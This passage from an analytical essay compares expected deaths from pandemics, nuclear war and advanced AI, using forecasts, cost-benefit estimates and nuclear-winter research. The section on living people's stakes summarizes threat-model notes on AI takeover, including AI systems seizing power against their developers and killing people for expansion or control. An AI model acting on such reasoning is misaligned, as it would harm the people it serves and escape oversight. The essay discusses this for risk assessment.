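The US death toll turned out to be much higher, at over 1.2 million confirmed deaths. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per life, the deaths alone are a loss of $17 trillion, and a 0.2 percentage point cut still just about pays for the measures. Counting life-years instead is less favourable because Covid mainly killed old people. If each victim lost ten years, and each year is worth the health department's $611,000, the loss from deaths is $7.3 trillion and the cut is worth about $15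 billion a year, half what the measures cost.

### Which sizes kill the most people

The risk of another pandemic like Covid may be higher than 1% a year. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues put it at 2–3% in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They simulated 100,000 versions of next year, modelling how outbreaks of influenza and new coronaviruses would spread through travel and how governments would respond. Averaged across the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year. Ebola and similar fevers add only 26,000.

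Hardly any simulated year looks like the average. Half the outbreaks kill around 120 people, and a few very large ones account for most of the deaths:

| Deaths in the outbreak | Share of outbreaks | Expected deaths a year | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 million | about 95% | 77,000 | 3% |
| 8–50 million | 3.1% | 720,000 | 29% |
| 50–100 million | 0.8% | 560,000 | 23% |
| 100–200 million | 0.48% | 670,000 | 27% |
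| Over 200 million | 0.14% | 450,000 | 18% |

Pandemics worse than Covid account for most of the expected deaths from smaller pandemics, while outbreaks that kill fewer than 8 million people contribute almost nothing. Even the deadliest group averages 330 million deaths, about 4% of humanity, so nearly all of the 2.5 million expected deaths come from pandemics below the tournament's 10% threshold. The victims are also younger than Covid's were. About 44% of the expected deaths are among people under 40, so counting life-years would reduce the value of preventing these pandemics by less than it does for a repeat of Covid.

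Marani and colleagues studied the same question using only the historical record. They measured each epidemic's intensity (deaths per thousand people in the world per year) and found that the chance of exceeding a given intensity is roughly proportional to intensity^−0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore about five times as rare (10^0.71 ≈ 5.1) but kills ten times as many people a year, so each tenfold step up in intensity contributes about twice as many expected deaths as the step below it.

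This pattern can't continue forever, since a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, and total expected deaths depend heavily on where it stops. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) used a corrected version of the historical estimates and capped intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the level the 1918 flu would have reached if it killed 100 million people. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as intense as Covid at 1 in 105. In their formula, pandemics milder than Covid account for about 13% of expected deaths.

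They report deaths as a monetary loss of $519 billion a year, but we can use their inputs to convert this into a number of deaths. The loss includes an increase for future income growth. Multiplying by (4% − 1.6%) ÷ 4%, where 4% is their discount rate and 1.6% their growth rate, removes the increase and leaves $311 billion. At their worldwide value of $1.3 million per life, that is about 240,000 deaths a year. Without the cut-off, the same steps give about 590,000, roughly half of them from pandemics that would kill more than a tenth of humanity in a single year.

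Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) considered only influenza in *Pandemic risk* and estimated 720,000 expected deaths a year. The table extends the three main estimates over the 74 years to 2100, holding risk and population constant.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues, with the cut-off | 240,000 | 18 million |
| Fan and colleagues, influenza only | 720,000 | 53 million |
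| Madhav and colleagues | 2.5 million | 185 million |

These estimates can be added, roughly, to the expected deaths implied by the 2022 tournament, which covered only pandemics that kill more than 10% of people. On the superforecasters' forecasts, AI causes about 30 million more expected deaths than pathogens whenever non-extinction catastrophes from both kill the same share of people. Smaller pandemics close that gap if they kill about 400,000 people a year on average. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate is too low for that, but the other two are high enough, and Madhav and colleagues' figure also puts pandemics well ahead of nuclear war. On the experts' forecasts, AI leads by at least 214 million deaths, so it stays first even after adding 185 million deaths from smaller pandemics.

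Madhav and colleagues' estimate looks high compared with the other evidence. They estimate a 0.8% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills more than 80 million people, about 1% of humanity. This implies a 45% chance by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 3.63% chance of killing that share of humanity, and its biorisk experts gave 8.14%. The formula that Glennerster and colleagues use gives about a 9% chance by 2100 of a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu, which is close to the experts' figure.

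The historical record also supports a lower number. If the yearly chance of a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths were 4.5%, as Madhav and colleagues estimate, we would expect about five since 1918. Only the 1918 flu and Covid were clearly that deadly relative to the world's population. Seeing two instead of five could easily be luck, and Madhav and colleagues argue that short records tend to miss the worst events and that viruses are now passing from animals to people more often. Their estimate also leaves out bacteria, diseases spread by insects, and pathogens unknown to science. But anyone who ranks biosecurity above AI because of the 2.5 million figure is relying on a model much more pessimistic than most of the alternatives.

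The choice of estimate also affects how effective biosecurity spending must be to break even. Madhav and colleagues expect pandemics to kill an average of 71,000 Americans a year. If each life saved is valued at $14.2 million, spending $30 billion a year would break even by preventing 3% of those deaths. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of worldwide deaths is about a tenth as high as Madhav and colleagues'. If the true American toll is also a tenth as high, the same spending would have to prevent about 30% of deaths.

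### Building vaccine factories before the outbreak

Among single measures, vaccine manufacturing has the best-developed cost-benefit case. It took about two years from the discovery of Covid to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and most of that time was spent expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. New production lines take months to set up, and equipment and trained staff run short when every country wants new lines at once.

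Glennerster and colleagues propose building much of this capacity in advance. Their programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that. With further investment once a pandemic began, the world could make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months. They estimate a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting until the next pandemic to invest, after allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them.

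Firms are unlikely to build vaccine capacity in advance on their own because they can't charge close to what early vaccines are worth. Covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while one estimate put the social value of having capacity in early 2021 to make one more course per year at $5,800. Governments also have some reason to wait for others to pay, since each country that builds in advance leaves more capacity for everyone else during the pandemic. Still, the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by preparing alone, and Brazil would gain $15 billion.

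Advance capacity is also cost-effective if saving lives is the only benefit counted. Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that it costs $4,000 per year of life saved. That is a third of world GDP per person and far below the values American agencies place on a year of life.

The calculation fits the present-generation view better than most such calculations because it keeps the population at its current size and counts losses only from the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid. But at the frequencies Glennerster and colleagues use, that pandemic is about 65 years away on average, so many of the people it threatens may not have been born yet. If Madhav and colleagues are right about the frequency, it will probably come much sooner, and more of the benefit will go to people alive today.

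AI safety has no programme with a comparable estimate. This makes vaccine capacity a safer purchase, though not necessarily a better one.

### Epidemics that people cause

Madhav and colleagues leave out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, where advanced AI could make the most difference. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. These included matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had done by April 2025.

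If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is a minimum, because the forecasts also include epidemics that kill more people.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the toll directly, but only for attacks by individuals or very small groups. He estimated that if future AI systems gave such people substantial help and no new safeguards were in place, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work estimated a smaller increase, from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year.

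Even 14,000 deaths a year is about 6% of the lowest estimate for natural pandemics. But Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the mean of such a skewed distribution is well above its median. He also leaves out attacks by states. The tournament's superforecasters thought engineered pathogens of all origins were slightly more likely than natural ones to kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. If they are right, lone attackers are probably a small part of the engineered risk.

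A trial by the nonprofit Active Site has since provided some direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a set of basic laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from the summer of 2025. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

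Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict these results. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

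This is weak reassurance, because the models in the trial are well over a year old. The forecasters also said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, experts said the risk would be 1.5% once AI passed the virology test. AI had already passed it when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet their forecasters gave a starting estimate of only 0.3%. The results may not contradict each other, because Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group with many more superforecasters. But the gap suggests that people expect more danger from an AI capability when they imagine it than when they already live with it. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey also disagreed enormously, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter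 at 1% or more.

### Which field gets the credit?

If someone uses AI to start a pandemic, the deaths can count under either AI or pandemics. The choice can change the ranking.

If catastrophes short of extinction kill 30% of people on average, the superforecasters' forecasts imply 74 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 45 million from pathogens, before adding smaller pandemics. Reclassifying deaths that involve both AI and pathogens changes this comparison but not the total. If a fifth of the AI deaths, about 15 million, would come from pandemics, counting them under pathogens makes the two risks about level, at around 60 million each. Counting all deaths from engineered pathogens under AI instead, on the grounds that AI will probably play some part in most future attacks, raises AI to about 94 million and lowers pathogens to 25 million.

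A funder cares more about what would prevent the deaths, but credit for prevention is just as hard to divide between AI safety and biosecurity. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI let many more people make a dangerous virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and made them harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The model safeguards are AI safety work by most definitions, while DNA screening is a standard biosecurity measure.

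There is no natural way to divide the 0.85pp reduction between the two safeguards, because each one's share depends on which comes first. If each alone would cut the risk by the same proportion, each has to multiply it by about 0.57 for the two together to lower it from 1.25% to 0.4%. The first then lowers the risk from 1.25% to 0.71%, a cut of 0.54pp, and the second lowers it to 0.4%, a cut of 0.31pp. An advocate for either field can claim nearly two-thirds of the benefit by assuming that their own field's safeguard comes first. If both advocates do this, they claim a total of 1.08pp, which is more than the 0.85pp that the safeguards achieve together.

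A funder can avoid the double counting by counting only what each safeguard adds to those already in place. If AI companies already have strong protections, DNA screening adds 0.31pp. If people can download equally capable models and remove the protections, screening adds up to 0.54pp, because it still works when the attacker's AI has no safeguards. Vaccine factories and respirators would also save lives whether or not AI played any part in a pandemic, including in natural ones. Better protections on AI models wouldn't help in a natural pandemic, but the same research might help prevent an AI takeover, which vaccines couldn't do.

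## Where does nuclear war rank?

Nuclear war could rise the most in the ranking when only people alive today count, because it could kill billions of people but probably not everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 54 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, while they thought an AI catastrophe was less than 6 times as likely as extinction from AI. Nuclear war's rank then depends mostly on whether a large war would cause a worldwide famine, which scientists dispute because they disagree about the smoke such a war would produce.

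### How likely is a large war?

Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* She put the yearly chance at 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Hellman's simpler approach gave a chance on the order of 1% a year that deterrence fails. Denkenberger and Pearce (2017), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, took a figure of about 0.3% for full-scale war from the literature. CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* uses about 0.1% for a war with at least 100 detonations in the United States, Russia or China.

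The largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
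| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Hellman | Deterrence fails | about 1% |
| Rethink Priorities | US-Russia war | 0.38% |
| Denkenberger and Pearce | Full-scale war | 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| CEARCH | At least 100 detonations in the US, Russia or China | 0.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

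The different events explain only part of the spread. The superforecasters' 1% is surprisingly low compared with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance by 2050 of a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. At 0.05% a year, the chance by 2100 of a war with 10 million deaths is just under 4%, about the same as the tournament's figure for wars at least 80 times as deadly. If half the wars in the newer forecast would kill less than a tenth of humanity, then on the superforecasters' numbers AI would cause more expected deaths than nuclear war, assuming that catastrophes short of extinction kill the same share of people in both cases.

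The median expert in the newer survey saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. A war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but experts put the chance of such a war at only 5%.

### From smoke to famine

Nuclear explosions over cities start fires, which can merge into a firestorm if there is enough to burn, and the hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and other processes soon remove soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, covers each step from the explosions to their effects on society.

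Xia and colleagues, whose 2022 estimates are among the most widely cited, modeled how different amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that countries stop trading food, stored food runs out in the first year, and people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive. The table gives four of their scenarios, which use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

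| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India-Pakistan, 100 warheads | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 million tonnes | India-Pakistan, 250 warheads | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | India-Pakistan, 500 warheads | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | US and allies against Russia, 4,400 warheads | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

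In the worst scenario, average temperatures over cropland fall by almost 15°C and crops produce about 90% fewer calories. Even then, Australia can feed itself, mostly on wheat, which is one reason to expect survivors. In the mildest scenario, the end of trade does more harm than the soot. Even after a normal harvest, about 350 million people would lack enough food if trade stopped and nobody changed what livestock eat.

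Rodriguez (2019), in *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?*, expected about 5.5 billion deaths from famine, with a range of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. Her figure is close to Xia and colleagues' 5.3 billion, but she assumed far less soot, between 13 and 67 million tonnes, with a central figure of about 30 million. In Xia and colleagues' results, 30 million tonnes leaves about 1.6 billion people without food. Combining her soot estimate with their harvest estimate therefore gives around 2 billion deaths, including direct ones.

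The figure of 4,400 warheads may also be too high. The largest scenario in the National Academies review has 2,000, because it assumes that countries would use only half their stockpiles and keep the rest to deter others.

### The dispute over smoke

The best-known challenge comes from Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate 50 small warheads. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but almost all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

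They agree with earlier studies about what soot would do if it got high enough, and their climate model gave similar results when they started it with 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13 km. *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, 2026) likewise reports that four climate models all simulated more than a decade of global cooling after 5 million tonnes reached the lower stratosphere. The disagreement is about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces it to how each group models the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city.

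CEARCH's companion model, *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, gives the rival soot estimates for the regional war as 0.2 million and 5 million tonnes. If the same 25-fold gap applied to a war between the United States and Russia, the 150 million tonnes in Xia and colleagues' worst case would shrink to 6 million, and most of the famine would disappear. But this is an extrapolation, since the Los Alamos team simulated only the regional war.

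A third team modelled individual fire plumes over India and Pakistan in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. According to ZME Science, the team found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. Both sides could therefore be right, but for different kinds of target.

The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and didn't choose between the competing results. It judged fires and their emissions to be one of the most uncertain parts of the chain, and noted that most models of rising smoke leave out moisture and cloud processes. Including them could change the results in either direction, because condensing water heats a plume and lifts it higher, while rain washes soot out. The committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare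 the results, as climate scientists already do.

### How far the dispute moves nuclear war

The table below gives expected deaths per year, using Rethink Priorities' chance of a US-Russia war and CEARCH's lower figure for a large war. The mild case assumes no famine, so it counts only the 360 million direct deaths. The severe case uses Rodriguez's figure of 5.5 billion deaths.

| Chance per year | Mild: 360 million deaths | Middle: 2 billion deaths | Severe: 5.5 billion deaths |
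|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1.4 million | 7.6 million | 21 million |
| 0.1% | 0.4 million | 2 million | 5.5 million |

If the tournament's expected deaths from AI are spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, they come to 0.6 to 1.4 million a year on the superforecasters' forecasts and 4.3 to 8.3 million on the AI experts'. With a 0.38% chance of war, nuclear war ranks well above AI on both sets of forecasts in the severe case. In the mild case, it is about level with the superforecasters' highest figure and far below the experts' figures. With a 0.1% chance, nuclear war ranks below AI on both sets of forecasts in the mild case. In the severe case, it is above the superforecasters' figures and within the experts' range.

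The estimate of 21 million expected deaths a year is probably too high. A 0.38% yearly chance of such a war adds up to about 25% by 2100. If the war reliably killed 5.5 billion people, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then would also be about 25%, roughly three times the nuclear experts' forecast in the tournament and six times the superforecasters'. Both groups must have thought the war was less likely or famine was far from certain.

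But only very strong scepticism about nuclear winter would justify leaving famine out of the ranking. Denkenberger and Pearce give a 20% chance that a full-scale war causes mass starvation in the United States. If the severe case has the same 20% chance and the mild case has the other 80%, the average death toll is 0.2 × 5.5 billion + 0.8 × 360 million, or about 1.4 billion, mostly from famine. At 0.38% a year, that is 5.3 million expected deaths, well above the superforecasters' figures for AI and within the experts' range.

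The mild case also leaves out deaths from the collapse of hospitals, power and trade. Its 360 million deaths, about 4% of humanity, would be too few to count as a catastrophe in the tournament.

### What could prevent the war

Arms control can reduce both the chance of a war and the number of warheads that could be used in one. The world's arsenals have fallen from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. But *Extinction of the human species* cites the non-renewal of New START, which limited American and Russian strategic warheads, as one reason for concern. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency* (2025) adds that the United States and China have no comprehensive treaty on strategic weapons.

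Williams and colleagues asked participants about six policies. The two favourites were a secure communications network that would still connect leaders during a crisis, and *failsafe reviews*, in which each nuclear-armed country looks for ways its weapons could be launched by accident or mistake. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, the reviews would cut it by 20%, and all six policies together would halve it.

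Participants also estimated how much $500 million would raise each policy's chance of adoption. For the network, experts put the chance at 15% without the money and 25% with it. Since the network would remove a quarter of a 5% risk, the money would lower that risk by 0.10 × 0.25 × 5%, or 0.125pp. The table shows this calculation for both policies and the resulting cost per life saved.

| Policy | Forecasters | Cut in risk by 2045 | Cost per life if the war kills 10 million | Cost per life if it kills 360 million |
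|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | Experts | 0.125pp | $40,000 | $1,100 |
| Crisis network | Superforecasters | 0.012pp | $420,000 | $12,000 |
| Failsafe reviews | Experts | 0.15pp | $33,000 | $930 |
| Failsafe reviews | Superforecasters | 0.003pp | $1.7 million | $46,000 |

These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians, but all are well below the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life. The costs per life based on the superforecasters' forecasts are 10 to 50 times those based on the experts', mainly because the superforecasters think war is less likely.

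Estimates for lobbying vary far more. CEARCH's *Shallow Report on Nuclear War* calculated that lobbying to limit arsenals would save about 3.3 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, years of healthy life lost to death or illness) per $100,000. That is 5,000 times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. The report warned that confidence in its estimate was low, and CEARCH later called the report out of date. CEARCH separately estimated that denuclearisation lobbying would save 248 DALYs per $100,000, which is about 40% as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity. The two estimates differ by a factor of 13,000, so neither is a sound basis for a ranking.

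### Feeding people afterwards

Preparing for a famine would save lives even if prevention fails. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* estimates that storing enough food would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Cheaper options include plans for rationing, agreements to keep trade open, moving crops to warmer places, and *resilient foods*, which people could produce with little sunlight. Examples are seaweed, mushrooms grown on dead trees, and bacteria that feed on methane.

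How many people starve after a nuclear war depends heavily on how food is distributed. In Xia and colleagues' models, the world could still feed everyone with 47 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere if countries shared food equally, wasted none, and gave people all the crops now fed to livestock. Without trade, the same amount of soot leaves 2.5 billion people without food. Perfect sharing after a nuclear war is unrealistic, but governments could save many people by achieving part of it.

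CEARCH estimates that a campaign costing about $1 million to persuade governments to prepare would prevent 6,000 expected deaths, or one for every $167. When illness and economic losses are included, the campaign would avert 24,000 DALYs per $100,000, about 30 times as many as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity. The estimate relies on policy experts, who gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of a major breakthrough in one country. CEARCH admits there is little evidence on how much such a breakthrough would improve the response to a famine. If the benefit were a tenth as large, preventing a death would cost about $1,700, and the campaign would still be around three times as cost-effective as the charities.

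An earlier CEARCH estimate looks much shakier. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a trial of one resilient food would avert an average of 10,000 DALYs per $100,000, but also gave a 53% chance that the trial would do less good than a donation to a GiveWell charity. A small chance of very large benefits made the average high.

The $167 figure doesn't depend heavily on nuclear winter. CEARCH puts the chance of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C at about 1 in 400 a year, and most of that risk comes from volcanoes. Someone who sides with Los Alamos on smoke can therefore still support food resilience. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches resilient foods, mainly objects that CEARCH underestimates both the chance of nuclear war and the soot it would produce. When CEARCH's researcher tried a more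 pessimistic soot assumption, the cooling at the 75th percentile rose from 0.66°C to 3°C.

Preparing for a nuclear winter also has risks. CEARCH warns that governments might be less reluctant to use nuclear weapons if they expected to survive the winter, and that rivals might mistake the preparations for plans to start a war. It thinks broader work on food security, which also covers volcanic eruptions and crop failures, would largely avoid both problems.

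Food resilience keeps its value on the present-generation view because it feeds people who are alive when the disaster strikes, whereas a refuge saves only its few occupants. The choice of food project may change, though. ALLFED focuses on the most extreme disasters partly because it expects them to do disproportionate damage to the long-term future. CEARCH finds that most of the expected harm comes from cooling of 1 to 4°C, where rationing, trade and diverting animal feed would help most. It recommends spending the next dollar on advocacy for those measures before new foods.

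## What do living people stand to lose or gain from advanced AI?

Nuclear war and pandemics can only make people worse off, but advanced AI could also give people alive today much longer lives. Many estimates of existential risk from AI include outcomes where machines take permanent control and most people survive, so "catastrophe" is less certain to mean death for AI than for the other two risks. Counting only the people who die can move AI out of first place in expected deaths. The possible gain in lifespan affects the ranking less, but it is a reason to treat making AI safer differently from delaying it, since a delay could cause some people alive today to miss that gain.

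### How much of the risk is a risk of death?

Multiplying Ord's estimated 10% chance of an AI existential catastrophe by the 8.2 billion people alive today gives 820 million expected deaths. This assumes that every such catastrophe kills everyone. If some would leave survivors, the figure has to be multiplied by the average share of people killed.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that share in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By takeover he means that AI systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. If that happens, he expects about 50% of living people to die on average, and gives literal extinction a 25% chance. He considers three causes of death:

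- **Industrial expansion.** AI-run industry might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, killing people as a by-product. Sparing them would probably cost the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually control, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, but it could still fail to protect people if rival AIs were racing one another or couldn't tolerate a short delay. He puts extinction from this cause at 15%, and average deaths at about 30% of people.
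- **The takeover itself.** Killing people might make it easier to seize power or keep it. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- **A wish to kill.** Training might leave an AI with harmful preferences about humans in particular. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

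He combines the three to get a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to 51%.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and others start from quite different guesses. One commenter gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about humans even a little. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). A commenter on that essay thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%.

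Others also expect loss of control to be more likely than extinction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared advanced AI with earlier developments such as human intelligence and corporations. Depending on how he combined the comparisons, the average chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 was 0.03–4%, while the chance that AI controls the resources humans now control was 16–26%. One participant in a forum debate, *Discussion Thread*, thought most existential risk from AI doesn't involve human extinction, though a noticeable fraction does.

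The table applies different shares to Ord's 10%. For comparison, if catastrophes short of extinction kill 30% of people, the nuclear experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply about 228 million expected deaths from nuclear war. On the same assumption, the biorisk experts' forecasts imply 153 million from the largest pandemics, or 338 million when the highest estimate for smaller pandemics is added.

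| Average share killed in an AI catastrophe | Expected deaths from AI | AI's rank among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 820 million | First |
| 50% | 410 million | First |
| 25% | 205 million | Third |
| 10% | 82 million | Third |

AI ranks below pandemics if the share is under 41%, and below nuclear war if it is under 28%. At Greenblatt's 50%, AI still ranks first, but not by much. The comparison slightly favours AI because Ord's estimate extends about two decades past 2100.

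Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about this share should change what anyone does. That makes sense for longtermists, because AI control could eliminate most of the future's value whether or not the people living under it survive. But if only people alive today count, lowering the share from 90% to 25% reduces expected deaths from AI by almost three-quarters.

Estimates that already refer to death need no such correction. These include the tournament's AI forecasts and a recent estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. On that estimate, the expected number of deaths is more than 820 million, and the deaths would come much sooner than Ord's figure implies.

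### What a death count leaves out

Surviving a takeover could still be terrible. An AI with only a weak preference for human survival might destroy the natural world and keep people in shelters. Even in milder cases, people would permanently lose the power to choose their governments or change the rules they live under.

Greenblatt's 50% already includes some of this harm, because he uses "death" broadly. If an AI rewired people's brains to make them approve of it, he would count them as dead. He also notes that some survivors could face outcomes as bad as death or worse.

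A simple way to count the harm to survivors of an AI takeover is to decide how bad life under AI control would be compared with death. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover in which half of all people die. If each survivor's loss is a tenth as bad as death, the expected harm is equivalent to 10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 8.2 billion, or 451 million deaths. If each survivor's loss is half as bad as death, the figure rises to 615 million.

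The value of a statistical life is little help in choosing that fraction because it is based on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. People would also disagree about the fraction. For example, someone who already lives under a dictatorship has less political power to lose. A fair ranking would have to make the same adjustment for people who survive a nuclear war but go hungry, or who lose their families in a pandemic.

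### Why a large risk could still raise life expectancy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He thinks superintelligence could bring that change by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

His simplest model has two options: never build superintelligence, or launch it now and accept a chance *x* that everyone dies at once. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if:

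**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%**

The result depends on very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Discounting future years also lowers the limit. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth about 33, because years several centuries away count for almost nothing. Putting those values into the inequality lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. At 7%, the default rate American agencies use for public investment, it would be about 26%.

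Bostrom adds in a footnote that *x* can stand for the expected share of people killed. He concludes that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence might be as high as 100%, since a takeover might not kill everyone. But that conclusion holds only if enough survivors also get very long lives, which an AI that merely leaves people alive might not provide.

### How long should people wait?

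The choice is not just now or never, since safety research could lower the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m₀* before launch and *m₁* after a successful one, while safety work shrinks the remaining AI risk at a continuous rate *r*. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which waiting should stop:

**risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

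If people have an average of 40 years left, *m₀* is 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105, and people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. At that point, another year of work would cut the AI risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and 81% of them would have survived the launch, so the expected loss from waiting is about equal to the expected gain.

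Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, and finally assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before. People seem to value years this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table shows the best delay as he adds each assumption.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
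|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also with life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Also with diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom emphasises that the best delays are usually modest. The results in the last column, where safety work is slow, are much less stable. Reasonable changes in the assumptions move the best choice between launching now and waiting three decades.

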